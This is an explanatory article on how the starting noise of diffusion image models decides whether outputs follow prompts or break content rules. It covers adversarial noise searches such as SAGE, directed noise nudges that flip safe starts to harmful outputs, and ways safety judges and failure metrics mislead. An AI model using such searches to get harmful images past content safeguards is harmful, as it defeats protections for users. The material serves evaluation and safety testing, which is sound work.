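To make this account exact, suppose a picture is a single number x. For one prompt, 98% of pictures cluster around x = −1 and are safe, while 2% cluster around x = +1 and break a content rule. Each cluster is a bell curve with standard deviation 0.2. The starting noise is also a single number, drawn from N(0, 1). The sampler is deterministic and reproduces the distribution of pictures perfectly.

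In one dimension, two deterministic paths can't cross, because from the crossing point onwards they would have to be identical. The sampler therefore keeps all starts in order, and a start that is higher than 90% of starts gives a picture that is higher than 90% of pictures. In other words, the map preserves quantiles:

$$x=F^{-1}(\Phi(z))$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of starts below z, and F(x) is the share of pictures below x. The lowest 98% of starts lead to the safe cluster, so the boundary lies where Φ(z) = 0.98, at z = 2.054.

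A start at z = 2.00 is higher than 97.72% of starts and gives x = −0.45, on the upper edge of the safe cluster. A start at z = 2.10 is higher than 98.21% of starts and gives x = 0.75, in the harmful cluster. This change of 0.10 in z moves the picture by 1.20, while the same change from 1.00 to 1.10 moves it by only 0.02.

The slope of the map explains the difference. Differentiating F(x) = Φ(z) gives

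$$\frac{dx}{dz}=\frac{\varphi(z)}{p(x)}$$

where φ(z) is the density of starts and p(x) the density of pictures. Between the clusters p(x) is tiny, so the slope is enormous, about 25,000 at the boundary. It is still finite, and the map is continuous. Some starts do lead to in-between pictures, but everything from x = −0.2 to x = 0.2 comes from a range of z only about 0.0007 wide.

The boundary also depends on the prompt. If a different wording raises the weight of the harmful cluster to 20%, the boundary moves to z = 0.842. Starting noise of z = 1.00, which was well inside the safe region under the first prompt, then gives a harmful picture.

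### From one dimension to 16,384

The example extends to the starting noise z of a 512 by 512 picture if one direction in the noise space decides whether the picture is harmful and the other directions affect only harmless details. The picture is harmful when the component of z along that direction exceeds 2.054, so the boundary between harmless and harmful starts is flat. The component of Gaussian noise along any fixed direction follows N(0, 1), so 2% of starts again lie beyond the boundary. This 2% is the per-prompt failure rate, the probability over random seeds that the prompt yields a failing image.

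A nudge of length 1.28, or 1% of the length of z, typically moves z only about 0.01 towards or away from the wall if its direction is random. A start with component 2.00 lies 0.054 short of the wall, so a random nudge of this size would carry it across about once in 25 million tries. A nudge aimed straight at the wall would need a length of only 0.054, or 0.04% of the length of z, to cross it.

The table shows the share of all starts that are safe at first and become harmful after one nudge of length 1.28. A start needs a component above 2.054 − 1.28 = 0.774 to become harmful under a directed nudge. About 22% of starts meet this condition, and subtracting the 2% that were already harmful leaves 20%.

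| Share of starts that are harmful | Position of the boundary | Safe starts made harmful by a random nudge | Safe starts made harmful by a directed nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.054 | 0.02% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.842 | 0.11% | 47% |

For the 2% prompt, a directed nudge succeeds about a thousand times as often as a random one. Even a starting noise with component 0, in the middle of the distribution, is only 2.05 from the harmful region, while noises from two different seeds are typically about 181 apart.

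### Where real models depart from the calculation

These figures describe an idealised model, and nobody has measured them in a real one. For directed nudges, assuming a flat boundary gives the lowest possible figure, because among all regions that hold 2% of Gaussian noise, a region with a flat boundary has the fewest starts within any given distance of it (a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality). If the harmful region is curved, or scattered in many pieces, at least 20% of starts are still safe but within 1.28 of it. The nudges can be harder to find in that case, because the best direction may differ from start to start, whereas with a flat boundary one direction works for every start.

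The flat boundary may make the model look more stable under random nudges than it is. A folded boundary like the one between the mountain and the lion has far more surface, so a random nudge near it is more likely to cross it. The effect on the overall rate of crossings depends on how much of the noise space lies near such folds, which the experiment by Lobashev and colleagues does not show.

Guidance makes the position of the boundary harder to predict from the training data. The one-dimensional map preserves quantiles because the sampler reproduces a known distribution, but strong guidance pushes the predictions away from the distribution the model learned. If 2% of the training pictures for some description are harmful, the share of harmful starts could be higher or lower. The calculation in 16,384 dimensions avoids this problem because it needs only the share of starts that give a harmful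 picture under the settings in use, which a tester can estimate by running many seeds.

The boundary is less meaningful when the sampler adds fresh noise, because a given z then has some chance of leading to each subject, and a small change to z can only shift the odds. When Lobashev and colleagues raised η from 0 to 0.1, the sharp borders in their map of image content blurred. In the cloning experiment by Biroli and colleagues, two copies made near the start of a run ended up in the same class only about as often as chance, so the starting noise had almost no influence on the class with that sampler.

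## What different starting noise does to prompt-following

Changing the seed, or letting the software choose one, replaces all of the starting noise, z. Most users never make smaller changes to it. How often an ordinary picture misses its prompt therefore depends on how much random draws of z differ from one another.

Object counts are useful for comparing seeds because each count is either right or wrong. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of one kind, varied the kind and the background, and generated 480 images from each of five seeds. CogVLM2, a model that answers questions about pictures, counted the objects. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0% of images, and the other four did so in 31.9%, 31.0%, 29.0% and 28.3%.

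If all five seeds were equally good, a spread this wide would appear about once in 8,000 experiments. But nearly all of this evidence comes from the best seed. The other four are within 3.6 points of one another, a gap that chance alone would produce more often than not. In a further test with new kinds of objects and 120 images per seed, the top seed scored 38.3% and the weakest 17.5%.

### Seeds and layout

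Li and colleagues attribute the difference to layout. They generated 64 images from each of eight seeds and averaged the cross-attention maps, which show the parts of the image where the model used the word for the object. The maps differed between seeds, so the objects tended to appear in different areas. Some seeds led to a two-by-two arrangement with room for four separate objects, while others led to crowded layouts in which objects often went missing.

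In one illustration using two-object prompts, the objects usually stood side by side along a diagonal with seed 50, and 14 of 16 images were correct. With seed 23, the objects often shared a very small area, and only 3 of 16 were correct. The researchers picked these two seeds to show the contrast, so most pairs of seeds probably differ less.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) describes a much larger survey, with 1,024 seeds, 22,512 prompts and about 46 million images from two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the single-step SDXL Turbo. One part combined 40 objects with 21 adjectives, in prompts such as "a round bowl". An object's position, size and apparent distance depended largely on the seed and changed little with the adjective. Style also varied with the seed. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, some seeds tended to produce grey pictures and others pictures with a border, whatever the prompt.

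The researchers also trained a classifier to identify which seed produced a picture. It was right for more than 99.9% of new pictures from either model, while guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) shows that SDXL Turbo often produces nearly identical pictures for one prompt across seeds, yet the classifier worked almost perfectly on that model. It probably detects traces of the starting noise that are too faint for a person to notice.

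Image quality is harder to attribute to individual seeds. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best seed had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 21.60 and the worst 31.97, and the ranking largely held for a second set of prompts. But this score also worsens when images lack variety, and images from a single seed share traits such as layout. That may be why a mixture of random seeds scored 19.33, better than the best single seed. A mixture of the 65 "golden" seeds scored 19.05, an improvement of only 0.28, compared with a difference of 10.37 between the best and worst single seeds.

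The way the researchers chose those 65 seeds also gives reason to doubt that some seeds are good in general. Each had to rank in the top 256 of 1,024 seeds on both the distance measure and a measure of human preference. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 64 seeds (256 × 256 / 1,024) would qualify by chance. The researchers found 65 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 67 for SDXL Turbo, so doing well on one measure barely raised a seed's chance of doing well on the other.

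### Do good seeds work on new prompts?

For a narrow task such as counting, the advantage at least partly carries over to new prompts. Li and colleagues scored 100 seeds separately for each count from two to six and for each of four spatial relations. They used the best three seeds for each task on 1,240 prompts with objects and backgrounds that were not used in the scoring. The table gives the percentage of correct images for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and for PixArt-α, a model with a different architecture.

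| Prompt asks for | SD 2.1, random seeds | SD 2.1, best seeds | PixArt-α, random seeds | PixArt-α, best seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 75.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 80.8 |
| Three objects | 43.3 | 62.5 | 50.0 | 61.7 |
| Four objects | 29.2 | 39.2 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Five objects | 23.3 | 21.7 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| Six objects | 16.7 | 18.3 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| One object on top of another | 23.1 | 25.0 | 31.9 | 33.8 |
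| One to the left of another | 18.8 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 28.1 |
| One to the right of another | 18.1 | 25.0 | 21.2 | 26.3 |
| One under another | 11.3 | 20.6 | 11.9 | 14.4 |

Each count has 120 test prompts, so a difference of 1.7 points is two images. The gains for three and four objects are much larger. Averaged over all counts, Stable Diffusion improved from 37.5% to 43.0% and PixArt-α from 34.3% to 40.3%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, judged the results, and human judges got almost the same average for Stable Diffusion with random seeds (37.8%).

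The number of objects still mattered far more than the seed. Even with the best seeds, Stable Diffusion drew six objects correctly in fewer than one image in five. Using only three seeds per task also made the images somewhat less varied. For the counting prompts, the score for how much of the model's normal range the images cover fell from 76.7 to 73.9.

Users also can't copy a list of good seeds from one model to another, because another model may turn identical noise into a different layout. Seed 50, which worked well in the illustration with two objects, sometimes added a photo frame in the survey of Stable Diffusion 2.0.

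### Why a benchmark average hides the effect

A test by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPrompter*, seems to contradict these results. They ran a benchmark of 1,060 varied prompts with five seeds. A vision-language model then answered about eight yes-or-no questions per prompt on whether each picture showed the requested objects, properties and relations. FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model from 2024, averaged 79.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.21 points across the five seeds. Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 60.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that the seed has a negligible influence on their results.

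That conclusion holds for the average, mainly because there are so many prompts. Let s be the standard deviation of a single prompt's score from one seed to another. If the prompts vary independently, the average over N prompts has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Multiplying the average score's standard deviation of 0.43 points by the square root of 1,060, about 32.6, gives a standard deviation of about 14 points for a single prompt, or roughly one question out of eight. A new seed could thus typically add or remove one requested detail in each Stable Diffusion picture while barely changing the benchmark score. For FLUX.1-dev, the same calculation gives about 7 points per prompt, though a standard deviation estimated from five seeds is imprecise.

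The contrast between a stable average and changing results for individual prompts is sharper when each picture either passes or fails. Suppose that each of 1,000 prompts has a 30% chance of failing with any given seed. With any one seed, about 300 prompts fail, give or take 14. With a second seed, about 300 fail again, but most of them are different prompts. On average, 210 prompts go from pass to fail and 210 from fail to pass. The overall failure rate would be at least as stable if the same 300 prompts always failed and the other 700 never did, so you can't tell from that rate whether the seed changes which prompts fail.

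Wu and colleagues also argue that the seed may change the layout but has little effect on whether the requested content appears, though one of their own experiments suggests otherwise. When they regenerated the Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures that had missing details, using the same prompts, the average rose from 72.1% to 73.8%. If the content did not depend on the noise, the new pictures would have missed the same details.

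Another reason to be cautious about the figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is that the paper elsewhere reports a score of 67.5% for this model on the same benchmark, 6.6 points above the five-seed average. That gap is about 15 times the reported standard deviation, so something other than the seed must have differed between the runs.

Why, then, did the five seeds in the counting experiment differ by almost 13 points over 480 images each? All of those prompts asked for four objects, so a seed that gave a roomy layout helped with most of them. If u is the standard deviation of a seed's effect on all prompts alike, the variance of the average is

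$$u^2+\frac{s^2}{N}$$

Adding prompts reduces only the second term. The first term is small in a mixed benchmark, because a layout that helps with "four coins" may do nothing for a portrait. It nearly disappears if the program sets the seed once and then draws fresh noise for every prompt, because the prompts then share no starting noise.

### Guidance scale, step count and sampler

These comparisons change the seed but not the guidance scale, the number of steps or the sampler, so they don't show how much those settings affect the failure rates. A direct test would use the same set of starting noises throughout, change one setting at a time, and count the off-prompt images for each prompt.

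In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, researchers started a 40-step DDIM run with one seed and switched to another partway through. The switch had no visible effect, and they concluded that the starting noise controls the content while later noise hardly matters. But DDIM adds no later noise at η = 0. If the researchers used that setting, the second seed had nothing to change, so the result does not show that later noise is unimportant in a sampler that adds it. The cloning experiment by Biroli and colleagues suggests that later noise does matter for class-level content.

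Their two models differ in training as well as in the number of steps, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of step count. Mannering and colleagues tested their method for adjusting the noise at guidance scales of 1, 2.5, 5 and 7.5. They measured how well the images matched their prompts on average, so their results don't show how much the match varied with the starting noise z.

Stronger guidance narrows the range of pictures a model produces for a prompt, so it may well reduce failures when most starting noise already leads to a correct picture. But if most starting noise leads to a picture that doesn't match the prompt, stronger guidance could make that mistake more consistent.

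### SAGE: a deliberate search for noise that fails

Random draws reveal common failures, but finding one that occurs once in 100,000 draws would take a very large number of images. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAGE, a program that searches for such failures directly.

SAGE's noise search starts with random noise z and a simple prompt such as "A photo of a cat". Image classifiers estimate the probability that the generated image shows a cat. Keeping the prompt fixed, SAGE calculates whether to raise or lower each entry of z to reduce that probability, adjusts the entries slightly, and repeats this up to 500 times.

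The calculation must trace an effect on the finished picture back through every sampler step, and the signal tends to fade on the way. Liu and colleagues therefore mix a small part of the change to z into the latent at a later step, which gives the signal a shorter path. They remove this shortcut before generating the final picture. In a check, the shortcut changed the classifier's top prediction for only 0.02% of 256,000 images.

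A search of this kind can also wrongly count a good picture of a cat as off-prompt because the classifier fails to recognise it. To make this less likely, the researchers combined several image classifiers with an object detector. They also added a classifier trained on drawings of edges, which has to rely on an object's shape because the drawings have no texture. In a test with 40 runs, people confirmed 32.5% of the finds without the edge classifier and 77.5% with it.

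In the main experiment, the researchers ran SAGE 512 times on 20 common kinds of object, including cats, cars and chairs. Three students from a group of seven rated how well each image matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a failure. The raters mostly agreed, with scores differing by no more than one point for 76.2% of the images.

The researchers also checked whether each noise block looked like a normal random draw. They used the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely a set of numbers follows a bell curve, and set limits on the mean and variance. They called a block that failed these checks an outlier. The baseline in the table is projected gradient descent, a standard search method without SAGE's shortcut.

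| Model and search | Finds according to the classifiers | Finds confirmed by people | Outliers among successful finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, baseline | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE | 100.0% | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd, baseline | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% |
| DeepFloyd, SAGE | 100.0% | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| GLIDE, SAGE | 100.0% | 88.9% | 8.6% |

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed the failure and the starting noise passed the checks in about 70% of SAGE runs, compared with about 3% of baseline runs. Some of this difference may be because the baseline ran at reduced numerical precision to fit into memory. Both methods needed the human check. Without it, every SAGE run would have counted as a success, even though the classifiers were wrong on about one in five of SAGE's finds on this model.

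### Distorted pictures and empty backgrounds

SAGE found two kinds of failure linked to the starting noise. In the first, the picture is so distorted that people can't recognise the object. The same noise often caused similar distortions with other prompts, so the problem seems to lie in how the model handles that noise rather than in the prompt. Classifiers sometimes disagreed with people about these pictures. For example, a white texture with black spots scored highly as a Dalmatian.

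In the second, the picture looks natural but shows a fitting background without the object. Such an image is clearly off-prompt, and a user could easily get one. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens by generating 5,000 pictures from random noise for each of five objects: umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp. The object was missing in 2.7% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50.5% from GLIDE, an OpenAI model from 2021.

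These rates probably overstate how often typical objects fail. The researchers ran SAGE on 1,000 kinds of object, ranked them by how quickly it found a failure, and chose five common ones among those where it found failures quickly. The rates are also averages over five prompts, so a rate of 2.7% could mean that each prompt fails 2.7% of the time, or that one fails 13.5% of the time and the others never do.

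A single word in the prompt can have a much larger effect. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually handled "A photo of a cat and fish", but when the researchers replaced "and" with "fighting", 97% of pictures had no cat. The model apparently took "fighting fish" as the name of a species. Almost every seed fails on a prompt like that, so changing the seed helps little. The seed matters more for "A photo of a cat playing with dogs", where 29% of pictures failed.

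The noise search looked for missing objects, not harmful content, and the paper's safety-critical images came from altered text embeddings instead.

### How small and how natural was the noise SAGE found?

Liu and colleagues describe their goal as a small change to z, but they allow each entry to move by up to 1. In a latent with 16,384 entries, the largest permitted change has the length

$$\sqrt{16{,}384\times 1^2}=128$$

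This is as long as z, and about 70% of the typical distance to another seed's noise. The limit on variance rules out many changes of that size. If a change is unrelated to z, its variance adds to that of z, so a limit of 1.05 leaves about 0.05 for the change. Such a change can have a length of up to about 29, which is still more than 20 times that of a 1% change. The paper gives the limits but not the typical length of the changes, so although SAGE is good evidence that noise can remove an object, it is weak evidence that a very small change is enough. Lobashev and colleagues found an abrupt switch between a mountain and a lion, which is much stronger evidence that a very small change is enough, though their prompt named no subject.

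The normality test has a more serious limitation, because it ignores where each number sits in the block. If someone rearranged an ordinary random draw so that the largest numbers were on the left and the smallest on the right, the test result would stay the same because the numbers would be the same. But a random draw would almost never have this pattern, and the model might respond to it very differently than to the original draw.

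Harrington and colleagues provide evidence that spatial patterns in the starting noise matter. They created "pink" noise by strengthening the broad, slowly varying patterns in ordinary noise and then restoring the normal variance. The pooled entries still follow a bell curve, so a test on them would hardly detect the change. With FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of FLUX, pink noise raised the average difference between pictures from the same prompt from 0.307 to 0.362 on DreamSim, a measure of visual difference. Some of SAGE's finds may therefore depend on spatial patterns that users would never encounter. Comparing neighbouring entries, or the strength of coarse and fine patterns, would help to detect these cases.

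Random draws fail the Shapiro–Wilk test 5% of the time at the threshold Liu and colleagues used, so SAGE's outlier rate of 12.7% is not far above the rate for ordinary noise. This is reassuring only about the features the checks can measure.

The researchers offer another argument that the distorted pictures can occur naturally. Starting from a noise block that failed, they widened the permitted range of each entry for as long as the failure persisted. They found connected regions in which every noise block they sampled gave a similar picture, and pointed out that such a region has a probability above zero. But that probability can be absurdly small. Even if the region admitted 99% of the normal values for each entry, a random draw would have to satisfy the condition 16,384 times over:

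$$0.99^{16{,}384}\approx 10^{-72}$$

The researchers also report distorted pictures in ordinary random sampling, which is better evidence, but they give no rate. For missing objects, the rates from random sampling show that the failure occurs with normal noise, since random draws are normal noise by construction.

SAGE also missed failures that must have been there. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, its search for natural backgrounds without the object succeeded in only 32.0% of cases, even for the five fragile categories. If 2.7% of random noise fails for a prompt, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least 99.8% of starting noise lies within a distance of 5 of some noise that fails, and SAGE could move much further than that. Its unsuccessful searches therefore reflect the difficulty of finding the right direction more than the safety of the surrounding noise, so they don't prove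 that a prompt is reliable.

These models all date from 2021 to 2023, so the rates should not be applied to current systems. In the fragile categories, objects were missing from about one in two GLIDE pictures, compared with one in 37 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Newer models may have improved further, but they may also have different weak categories.

### Searching for noise that follows the prompt

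A search that can move z towards a failure can also move it towards a picture that matches the prompt. Some researchers use the same idea to steer away from harmful content, but most of the methods that Mannering and colleagues review aim to improve image quality or prompt-following.

The simplest approach is to generate pictures from many starting noises and keep the best. This needs no change to the model but multiplies the computation. Other methods, such as InitNO, adjust z by tracing an error back through the model, much as SAGE does. InitNO bases the error on cross-attention maps, with the aim of keeping subjects from blending together. Methods such as ReNO use a separate network to grade the finished picture. These calculations can take a lot of computation. Mannering and colleagues cite an estimate that one of these methods, DOODL, would need 83 days on a single A100 graphics processor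 to complete a standard benchmark. A third approach trains a network in advance to improve the noise. Each picture then takes little computation, but the training requires data and a lot of computation.

Their own method adjusts z by the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, and needs no training or backpropagation. Each computed step is capped at 0.5, so ten of these steps move z by at most about 5, or 4% of its length in a latent with 16,384 entries. The method also adds a little random noise at every step to keep z close to a normal draw. Over ten steps, this noise moves z by about 13, further than the computed steps do, but mostly in directions unrelated to the prompt.

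Mannering and colleagues report that the method improves the match between picture and prompt and runs four times as fast as InitNO with a third of the memory. Like SAGE's normality test, their rescaling of z ignores how the entries of z are arranged, since the arrangement does not affect its length. This may even be useful here, because the researchers observed that their method adds a faint structure to the noise that corresponds to the prompt and that an ordinary random draw would rarely contain.

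Developers can also train the model so that users no longer need special noise. Li and colleagues generated pictures from their best seeds, corrected the captions that did not match, and trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on these pairs. With random seeds, the new model drew the right number of objects in 51.3% of images, up from 37.5%, and its accuracy on spatial relations rose from 17.8% to 36.6%. But training on pictures from random seeds, also with corrected captions, achieved 49.2% and 32.0%, so most of the gain came from further training with accurate captions rather than from the good seeds.

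Some newer models often produce similar pictures from different starting noise. Harrington and colleagues generated sets of four pictures per prompt and measured their variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. With random noise, the average score was 2.0 for both SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell. When the researchers adjusted the four noise blocks together to make the pictures differ more, the score rose to 4.0 for SDXL Turbo and 2.8 for FLUX.1 schnell. The models can therefore produce more varied pictures than random seeds normally yield.

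Harrington and colleagues measured variety, not missing objects, so their results do not show whether these models follow prompts more reliably. However, if a model with so little variety leaves out a requested object with one seed, it may also do so with the next. Failure rates for individual prompts would then be closer to 0% or 100% than they were for Stable Diffusion, and regenerating the image would help less often. FLUX.1-dev varied less between seeds than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which fits this pattern, but with only five seeds per model the difference could also be chance.

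## Measuring failures over many seeds

To find out whether a new seed is likely to fix a bad image, a tester has to run every prompt with several seeds and keep the results for each prompt separate.

### Three rates

Suppose a tester generates K images from each of N prompts, with a new random seed for each image. The judge's label $y_{ik}$ is 1 if image k of prompt i fails and 0 if it passes. The per-prompt failure rate $p_i$ is the probability that a new seed makes prompt i fail. The tester estimates it by the share of failures among the K images:

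$$\hat p_i=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}y_{ik}$$

The mean rate is the average of these shares over all prompts:

$$\hat m=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i$$

The any-hit rate counts a prompt as soon as one of its images fails:

$$\hat A_K=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k\,y_{ik}\qquad\text{with expected value}\qquad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

If model A always fails on 15% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B fails 15% of the time on every prompt, both have a mean failure rate of 15%. With ten images per prompt, however, model A has an any-hit rate of 15% and model B has one of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. A user who enters one of model A's bad prompts gets a bad image every time and has to reword the prompt. With model B, no prompt is reliable, but a user who gets a bad image will probably get a good one on the next attempt.

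Real models lie between these extremes. For a given mean rate m, the expected any-hit rate ranges from m, when each prompt either always or never fails, to $1-(1-m)^K$, when all prompts fail equally often.

In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both rates for four models. They generated ten images from each of the 4,703 prompts in I2P. Schramowski collected these prompts from real users because the prompts were likely to produce inappropriate images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported rates.

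| Model | Mean rate | Any-hit rate, K = 10 | Any-hit rate if all prompts failed equally often | Failing images among prompts with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 24.7% | 54.0% | 94.2% | 46% |
| Qwen-Image | 41.7% | 75.7% | 99.5% | 55% |
| PixArt-XL | 42.6% | 66.4% | 99.6% | 64% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 45.7% | 77.8% | 99.8% | 59% |

All four any-hit rates are far below what they would be if every prompt were equally risky, so the failures are concentrated in some of the prompts. But the seed also matters, since fewer than half of the images failed among FLUX.1 Dev prompts that failed at least once. PixArt-XL has a slightly higher mean failure rate than Qwen-Image but fails on fewer prompts, so which one looks safer depends on the statistic.

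The choice of metric can also determine whether a safety method appears to work. When Xue and colleagues applied SAeUron, a method for suppressing unwanted concepts inside a model, to FLUX.1 Dev, the mean rate fell from 24.7% to 21.0% while the any-hit rate rose from 54.0% to 57.3%. Most of these prompts are risky, so the figures don't measure how often the model produces harmful images that users didn't request.

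Any-hit rates are comparable only at the same K. A prompt that fails 15% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one failure in two images and an 80% chance in ten. Models A and B look identical with one image per prompt, but a tester can tell them apart with two by also counting the prompts for which both images fail. Both images fail for 15% of model A's prompts and about 2% of model B's.

### How many images a claim needs

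If a prompt fails with probability p, all n images pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. After n clean images, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value for which this probability is 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Clean images from one prompt | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
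| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

A prompt that produces sixteen clean images may still fail one time in six. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 images with no failures, or about 4,740 if the plan allows one failure.

A model whose failure rate is below the limit can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, all 2,995 images will be clean only 22% of the time. At a true rate of 0.01%, the model passes 74% of the time. A tester who expects a rate near the limit therefore needs a larger sample and a passing rule that allows several failures.

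Testing many prompts with a few images each limits the average failure rate but can miss a prompt that fails often. If 1,000 prompts give three clean images each, the mean failure rate for these prompts is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. One of them may still fail half the time, since such a prompt has a one in eight chance of giving three clean images. The evidence about other prompts of the same kind is weaker. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, as in model A, the second and third images add no information, and 1,000 clean prompts show only that fewer than 0.3% of such prompts fail, again at 95% confidence.

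The same problem affects the error bar on a mean rate. If V is the variance of the failure rates from prompt to prompt and W is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat m)=\frac{V}{N}+\frac{W}{NK}$$

when the prompts are a random sample. More seeds reduce only the second term. With 1,000 prompts and ten images each, the standard error is 0.36 percentage points for model B but 1.13 points for model A. Treating all 10,000 images as independent gives 0.36 points for both, which is about three times too small for model A. For a fixed number of images, a tester who wants an accurate mean should therefore use many prompts, while one who wants to know whether a particular prompt is safe needs many seeds.

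These formulas assume that different prompts use unrelated noise. Xue and colleagues instead calculated each seed as 42 plus the prompt number plus the image number. Prompt 100 therefore shares nine of its ten seeds with prompt 101, and the 47,030 images use only 4,712 different seeds. Each prompt still gets ten different seeds, so its own estimate is sound. But a seed that tends to produce a bad layout can affect ten neighbouring prompts, and the usual error bar does not account for this.

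### Errors by the judge

When harmful images are rare, most of the images a judge flags may be harmless. Suppose one image in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge detects 90% of harmful images and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Among 100,000 images, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful images and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged images, about 8%, are harmful, and the measured rate of 1.1% is about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

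If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and q the share of images the judge flags, then

$$q=dp+f(1-p)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

A tester can use this to correct the measured rate, but only with a very accurate value of f. If the judge's real false-alarm rate is 1.2% and the tester assumes 1%, the corrected estimate is 0.32%, more than three times the true value. If the real rate is 0.8%, the estimate is negative.

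Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *No Safe Dose*. They trained seven versions of one model on datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures, then generated one image from each of 1,000 safe prompts with every version. An automated judge flagged between 5 and 15 images per version, 71 of 7,000 in total. They attribute these flags to classifier noise, and the counts are consistent with that explanation because they vary no more than expected by chance. But a true rate of one harmful image in 1,000 would add only about one image per version, too few to detect in these counts. People would have to look at the flagged images to tell whether any were actually harmful.

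Comparisons between models depend less on the choice of judge than absolute rates do. Friedrich and colleagues gave the same images to four judges. For the model version trained without unsafe pictures, the share of images judged unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, mostly on prompts that sought harmful content. But every judge ranked that version as safer than those trained on 1.2% and 5% unsafe pictures.

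False alarms distort the any-hit rate even more than the mean, because each extra image is another chance for a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a completely safe prompt has a 9.6% chance of at least one flag in ten images. Schramowski estimates a much higher false-alarm rate, roughly 9%, for the judge he used with I2P. That judge combines Q16, a general classifier for inappropriate images, with the nudity detector NudeNet, and flags an image if either does.

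If this judge wrongly flagged each safe image with an independent probability of 9%, 61% of safe prompts would have at least one flag in ten images. Xue and colleagues used the same pair of classifiers, but the any-hit rate for FLUX.1 Dev was only 54.0%, even counting any real failures. False alarms must therefore be rarer on these images or concentrated in certain prompts. A person would have to check the images to determine how much of the 54.0% comes from real failures and how much from false alarms.

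Judges can also make a model look safer than it is by labelling damaged images as safe. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, found that 80.0% of the images Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced from 50 prompts with offensive and complicated wording were damaged, with garbled text or meaningless patches. Across the models they tested, the judge labelled 99.4% of damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. When the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, 75.5% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were still damaged, so the cause was probably poor understanding of the prompts rather than a safety mechanism.

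Suppose a judge flags 10% of a model's images as harmful and another 80% are too damaged to interpret. Half of the intelligible images are then harmful, and a newer version that follows the prompts better could produce harmful images much more often with the same safety training. A test should therefore count damaged images separately from safe ones.

### What existing tests measure

The table compares tests of harmful content with GenEval, a widely used test of prompt-following.

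| Test | Prompts | Images per prompt | Judge | Main statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, as run by Xue and colleagues | 4,703, mostly risky | 10 | Q16 or NudeNet | Mean and any-hit rates |
| *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | 6,432 risky | 2 | Vision-language model with a description of the expected harm | Any-hit rate |
| Test by Leng and colleagues | 1,184 risky | 10 | Moderation API | Per-prompt failure rates |
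| Test by Friedrich and colleagues | 1,000 safe, 9,000 adversarial | 1 | Four safety classifiers | Mean rate for each kind of prompt |
| GenEval | 553 | 4 | Object detector | Share of correct images |

I2P is the most useful of the safety tests for studying seeds, partly because its prompts are often vague. An automated text classifier rated only 1.5% of them toxic, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39% of the time in Schramowski's original test. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* criticises I2P and similar sets because their prompts often produce risky images through ambiguity and the model's randomness. This is a drawback when measuring how a model responds to clear harmful requests, but it helps when testing the effect of the starting noise, because different seeds can lead to different readings of the same prompt.

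*T2I-RiskyPrompt* rewrote its prompts to make the risky meaning clear and removed those for which Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX did not produce the intended content. This selection favours prompts that fail often and may raise the measured rates, especially for those two models. The paper's judge is 91.8% accurate, but it checks only for the content each prompt is meant to produce. It would miss unrequested nudity if the prompt's description mentioned only weapons.

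That accuracy would also be far too low for measuring rare failures. If the judge classified 91.8% of both harmful and safe images correctly, and one image in 1,000 were harmful, only about 1% of the images it flagged would be harmful.

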